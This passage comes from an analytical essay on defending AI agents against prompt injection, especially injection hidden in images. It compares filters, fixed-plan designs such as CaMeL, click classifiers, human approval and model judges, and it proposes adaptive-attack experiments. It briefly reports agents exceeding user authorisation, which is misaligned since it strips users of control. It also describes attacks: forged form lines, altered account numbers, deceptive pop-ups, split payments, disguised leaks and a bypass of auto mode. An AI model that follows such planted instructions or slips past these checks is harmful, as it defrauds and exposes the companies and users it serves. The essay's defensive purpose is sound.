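In one-off physical and simulated demonstrations, the defence stopped a robot arm from touching wet paint, ignored a billboard telling a car to turn, and rejected a rooftop marked safe for a drone because there were people on it. The larger tests used models that are now old, and the team wrote the judge's rules for each setting, which must have helped. The defence was much weaker against pixel changes made with full access to the model, which let 34 to 56 per cent of misleading instructions succeed. The team argues that an attacker would have to deceive two separate stages,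 but it did not run an attack designed to do that. Even without one, text that falsely declared a task finished caused some trouble, because the first call transcribed it and the transcription then acted like a text injection on the later calls.

The study answers the objection that screening and training force a system to either obey signs or ignore them. A system that considers the user's purpose can do better than one that does either. This has not yet been tested against a persistent attacker.

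### Following a printed form

An office assistant faces this problem whenever a user gives it a form. Suppose a new customer sends the company a supplier registration form, and an employee photographs it and types "fill this in and do what it says". The form asks for the company's registration number and a recent bank statement, with instructions to email everything to a certain address. An attacker has added a line asking for the company's customer list.

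A filter or model that rejected every instruction in a picture would be useless here, because the employee wants the instructions on the page followed. The attacker's line appears to be one of them. It also resembles the rest of the task, and Cao and colleagues found that screen attacks were most successful when they resembled the task.

The three-call defence makes one decision about each image, but this form has several legitimate lines and one deceptive one. If the judge classified the form as helpful, the assistant would plan from the form alone, including the request for the customer list. To handle this case, the judge would have to assess each line separately.

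A well-trained model might do that, since nobody needs a customer list to register a supplier. Newer models are probably better at such judgements than the seven in the study.

But suppose the attacker had changed only the email address. The line would look exactly like the one on a genuine form, and the bank statement would go to a stranger. As with a false account number on an invoice, neither a better filter nor more training could expose the change without a record from outside the page.

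### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Supporters of screening and training could show that these defences are enough by passing a stricter version of the test proposed for silent changes. A current model and its filter would have to protect the dummy accounts with no check on the tool calls. The attackers would know how the filter worked and could practise on a copy of the whole system, with a budget such as 1,600 queries per image. Some attackers would be human, because Nasr and colleagues' contestants found attacks that the automated search missed. The researchers would then try the finished images on requests and situations that the attackers had not practised on.

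Each image would appear with two requests, one that tells the system to follow the instructions in the image and one that does not. A form, for example, would come once with "do what it says" and once with "summarise this". A system that always ignored the instructions would fail half the trials, and so would one that always obeyed them. Ordinary software would compare the system's tool calls with the correct ones, because Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can be fooled.

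The researchers would report both kinds of error for each situation, after one attempt and after many. They would need far more than 14 situations. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, they would need about 300 to rule out that more than 1 per cent of situations are vulnerable.

A second group of trials would use the same model without the filter but with output-level controls. If the filtered system caused no more harm than the controlled one and completed as many legitimate tasks, a company could reasonably drop the controls. If the filtered system kept failing in a few situations that involved payments or private data, low average harm would not justify relying on it there. Even if it passed, the trials would have to be repeated for new models and stronger attackers because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at most fail to prove a defence broken.

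## What output checks catch, what they miss and what they cost

Output-level controls, like filters and training, have to provide security and still allow useful work. Researchers have measured both since 2025, but nearly always with attacks written as text. The main gap in the case for these controls is the shortage of tests in which attackers adapt to defences that inspect screenshots or proposed actions. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) knew of no such test before theirs, reported in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*.

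Results from text attacks should also hold for image attacks when the control is a rule that compares an account number with the company's record, because the rule never receives the image. They are a poor guide to how well a check that examines the screen will work, because the image that steers the assistant could also steer the check.

### Fixed plans and tool limits

In results published in 2025, CaMeL cut attack success on AgentDojo's 97 tasks to nearly zero while the agent still did well at its ordinary work, as Li, Wen and colleagues note in *AgentDyn* (2026). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL again with newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent handing out the work, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when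 every agent used it. The attacks that still worked all succeeded at a handover, where one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. When the team sent such text through a separate data channel, no attack succeeded.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. CaMeL cut the rate on GPT-4.1 from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit there. Peters-Gill and colleagues also left CaMeL's policies on tool arguments switched off, so their figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan, not protection against a changed account number.

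Planning in advance also reduces the number of ordinary tasks that models complete. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points, which suggests the loss will shrink as models improve.

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes planning look too easy, since only 6 of its tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in their benchmark require this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives their results for GPT-4o. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions as it works, and DRIFT lets a validator approve departures from an initial plan. The table also includes PIGuard, a text filter, for comparison.

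| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed no tasks. DRIFT stopped nearly all the attacks but lost a little under half the tasks, and it did better than the filter on every measure.

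The result is somewhat harsh on CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, whereas CaMeL's design can refer a doubtful step to the user. CaMeL is still limited on requests such as "fill this in and do what it says".

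### Tests on screens

Planning in advance is harder when the agent works by mouse and keyboard. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed and repeated them with their version of CaMeL. The protected agent completed 28 per cent on the first attempt and 57 per cent within five, though the second figure holds only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

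They also ran one of the few tests of such a design against altered pixels. Altered pixels in an advertising banner led the quarantined model to report the wrong place to click. A second model checked the first one's answers but failed to stop the attack, even with settings that blocked many harmless clicks. Adding this check raised token use to about 6.6 times the original.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a newer design that completes many more tasks. It masks the whole screen by default and shows the planning model only the parts that outsiders cannot change, such as toolbars. The harness blocks clicks and typing everywhere else. In tests with the open model Qwen3.8-27B and attacks adapted from *RedTeamCUA* (Liao et al., 2026), the system completed 86.2 per cent of the tasks and no attack succeeded. Foerster and colleagues' system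 completed 18.5 per cent. The user first has to list trusted sites and contacts, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who takes over one of them.

Zhang and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. They built 360 web pages with pop-ups that made ordinary requests, such as to sign in again or prove that the visitor was human. Each pop-up's button led to an attacker's page or file, but the destination appeared only in the page's HTML. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could revise each pop-up up to ten times. On average, the attacks fully succeeded about 92 per cent of the time, both against agents that received only screenshots and against those that also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

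DeAction, one of the defences, compares each proposed action with the user's task before it runs, but it receives the same screenshot as the agent. The averages combine its results with those of detectors and written warnings, so they do not show how well it did on its own. None of the defences was a fixed rule about destinations. The harness can check a link's destination before following it, and a ban on downloads and sign-ins at unlisted sites would have applied no matter how innocent the pop-up looked.

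### Harm that looks like normal work

Some attacks never produce a tool call. Suppose the employee asks whether a supplier's bank details have changed, the assistant wrongly answers that they have not, and the employee then pays by hand. Ding and colleagues' covert images produced wrong answers of this kind, chosen by the attacker. Controls on actions do not prevent this, and Seip and colleagues deliberately exempt the final reply from their rules. Supporters of these controls can answer that no money moves until a person acts, and that the company can apply the same record check to payments made by hand. That works for bank details but does not help someone who wanted a contract summarised, where the best available control may be to show the relevant part of the page beside the answer.

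A harmful value can also be valid for a permitted tool, as with the account ending in 9062. Seip and colleagues tested attacks in which the false value had the same form as the right one. In their system, one component works out from trusted sources what the value should be, without receiving the proposed value, and ordinary software then compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get their own value approved. This is a more general form of the company-record check, and it too works only if an independent source exists.

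Checking each call separately can also miss an attack spread across several calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the policy didn't limit the total, and never when it did.

Leaked data can pass as ordinary output, as when Ghostcommit copied passwords into code as a list of numbers. A check that looks for recognisable secrets has the same weakness as image filters, because its designers have to anticipate every disguise. It is better to control where data may go, whatever it looks like. CaMeL's labels stay with a value when the program transforms it, although Peters-Gill and colleagues' handovers show that a label gives no protection once another agent ignores it. OpenAI's check on web addresses follows a similar idea and can show the user the information about to be sent, which the user can judge if it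 is still readable. Keeping secrets the assistant does not need out of its reach is more dependable.

Clicks are the hardest case because the tool call contains only a pair of coordinates. *Visual Confused Deputy* gives a name to what can go wrong. The agent means to press one element, but the click lands on another:

element at the clicked position ≠ element the agent meant to press

This can happen when the agent misjudges a position, someone tampers with the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click. The paper cites an evaluation in which 56.7 per cent of agents' actions missed their target, so the problem exists even without an attacker.

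The paper's two classifiers, one for the click's target and one for the agent's stated reason, take about 14 milliseconds. On 260 screenshots of professional software, the best combination caught 87.4 per cent of wrong clicks and blocked 11.2 per cent of correct ones. If those errors were independent, about 70 per cent of tasks with ten correct clicks would have at least one of those clicks blocked.

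Buttons such as "Send" look the same whether pressing them is harmless or not. In a test with 20 such scenarios, the image classifier caught none of the harmful clicks, while the classifier that checks the agent's reasons caught them all. But the harmful reasons were explicit, such as sending stolen keys. An agent deceived by a picture would probably give an innocent reason. In Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups, the agent pressed the button it meant to press, so there was no mismatch to find. *Visual Confused Deputy* does not test its classifiers against attackers who try to fool them, and it does not check typed text, such as an account number.

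### When the check is a person

User confirmation seems to cover all these cases, since a person can ask what a button does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents rely heavily on repeatedly asking the user for permission, and that the only alternative is often a model that users have little control over.

Many approval requests tell the user too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask for approval without giving any context, and most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do.

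For the payment to 9062, a useful request would show the account number from the tool call beside the number on record, because few employees will remember the right one. It would also show the amount and the total already paid to that supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone, and this payment cannot be.

Even a clear permission request fails if the user doesn't read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they object when they stop to read. At some point, 62 per cent of users have turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

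Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks and, partway through, received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused, and the share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers risked less than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with its own classifier. Neither condition changed during a session, so they do not explain the decline. The decline may still overstate the effect of fatigue, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

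*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that effective oversight often lapsed without the user noticing.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effect of an action. The agents completed all 97 AgentDojo tasks, averaging 0.75 requests per task. Software stood in for the approvers, so the test shows how few requests are necessary but not whether people would read them. In a simulation of fatigue, fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones mattered. For the expense assistant, a request about a mismatch with the supplier record would matter.

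### When the check is another model

In Anthropic's study, auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers had received, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on.

The classifier did worse on actions that were less obviously dangerous. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

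The same version blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. An agent that makes 200 calls would therefore be wrongly blocked slightly less than once on average, and can usually try another route. This low rate comes with more missed unauthorised actions. The quick first stage alone would miss only 6.6 per cent of them, but it would block 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls.

An outside test produced far worse figures. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich built 128 routine maintenance scenarios that varied in how clearly the user specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses may be file edits, which auto mode can allow without running the classifier. The 81 per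 cent figure is unlikely to be typical because vague requests are the hardest to judge, but employees do make such requests, for example by typing "sort out this invoice".

To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent had succeeded without it, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop. The effect of a judge is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's Auto-review mode. The two modes may differ in other ways, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. In some of the tasks, the agent used a browser through screenshots, which makes this one of the few published tests of such a check on an agent that works from images.

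Willison (2026) describes a later attack that got past auto mode. Johann Rehberger says it works 80 per cent of the time. The agent ran code that looked routine but loaded harmful code from another file. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

A judge that sees the invoice could compare the printed account number with the one in the call, but an instruction in the invoice could then steer the judge too. More information also does not always help. Anthropic's classifier did worse at spotting unauthorised actions when it also received tool results and Claude's own messages, though that test was not about attacks. A developer could instead give the judge only the account number from the call and the one on record, but ordinary software can compare those without a judge.

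### Three assistants compared

An assistant that only reads invoices and answers questions needs very few checks. The harness gives it no tools for making payments, writing files or sending messages, and stops its replies from loading outside images or opening unfamiliar addresses. These limits block almost no useful work, because the assistant seldom needs to send anything. Nearly all the remaining risk is that the assistant will give false answers, which these rules do not address.

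For the assistant that pays invoices, the most valuable check, comparing each account with the company's records, also takes little work. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month, and 30 come from new suppliers or give new bank details. The check would let the other 970 through and hold those 30 until somebody phoned the supplier. Asking an employee to approve every payment would produce 1,000 requests a month. If employees refused bad payments as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused bad actions after 50 requests, they would stop about one in twenty of them.

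Checks are hardest for an assistant that controls a whole computer, because the harness has to work out what each click would do and the developer cannot list every possible action in advance. Seip and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of useful work need not be large, but their system needs rules for each application and website, and a list of whom to trust. If the developer blocks the bank's website and provides a dedicated payment tool instead, the payment check works as it does for the second assistant, but the computer-controlling assistant can still delete files or send messages with the mouse.

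### Measuring what a check adds

An experiment on all three assistants could determine how much output-level controls add. Each assistant would use a current model and be tested in four versions: with no check, with fixed rules, with a judge that never receives the image, and with a judge that does. Attackers would prepare separate images for each version, knowing how its check worked. They would try false answers, split payments and disguised leaks as well as changed account numbers.

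The difficulty is that strong models now resist most attacks, which leaves a check little to do, as in the Trajectory Labs test. The rate of harm has two parts:

harm = P(model proposes the harmful action) × P(check allows it, given that proposal)

Liao et al. measured attempts separately from successes and started each test at the point where the agent encountered the injection. Researchers could go further and insert the harmful tool call themselves, as though the image had already steered the model. This would directly measure how often an output check misses such calls. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 inserted calls without a miss would show that the check lets through fewer than 1 per cent of them.

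Testing a judge on inserted calls would not be enough if the judge also receives the image. Suppose a model proposes a false payment in 1 per cent of trials and the judge misses 17 per cent of inserted false payments. If the two failures were independent, a false payment would go through in 0.17 per cent of trials. But the images that steer the model might also steer the judge, which could then allow almost all of those payments and leave the rate near 1 per cent. The researchers would have to run the model and the judge together on the same adapted images and compare the result with the product of the two separate rates.

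Researchers would need to test confirmation with people who process payments for a living. They would mix a few false requests into a normal day's work, and vary how many requests came before the false ones and whether each request showed the account on record. For every version, they would also count the legitimate tasks completed, the false blocks and the staff time spent on approvals and phone calls. If fixed rules stopped nearly all false payments with few false blocks and little staff time, a company would have good reason to install them however robust its model was. If a judge that receives the image did no better than no check once attackers had adapted to it, it would add delay and false blocks without protecting the company.
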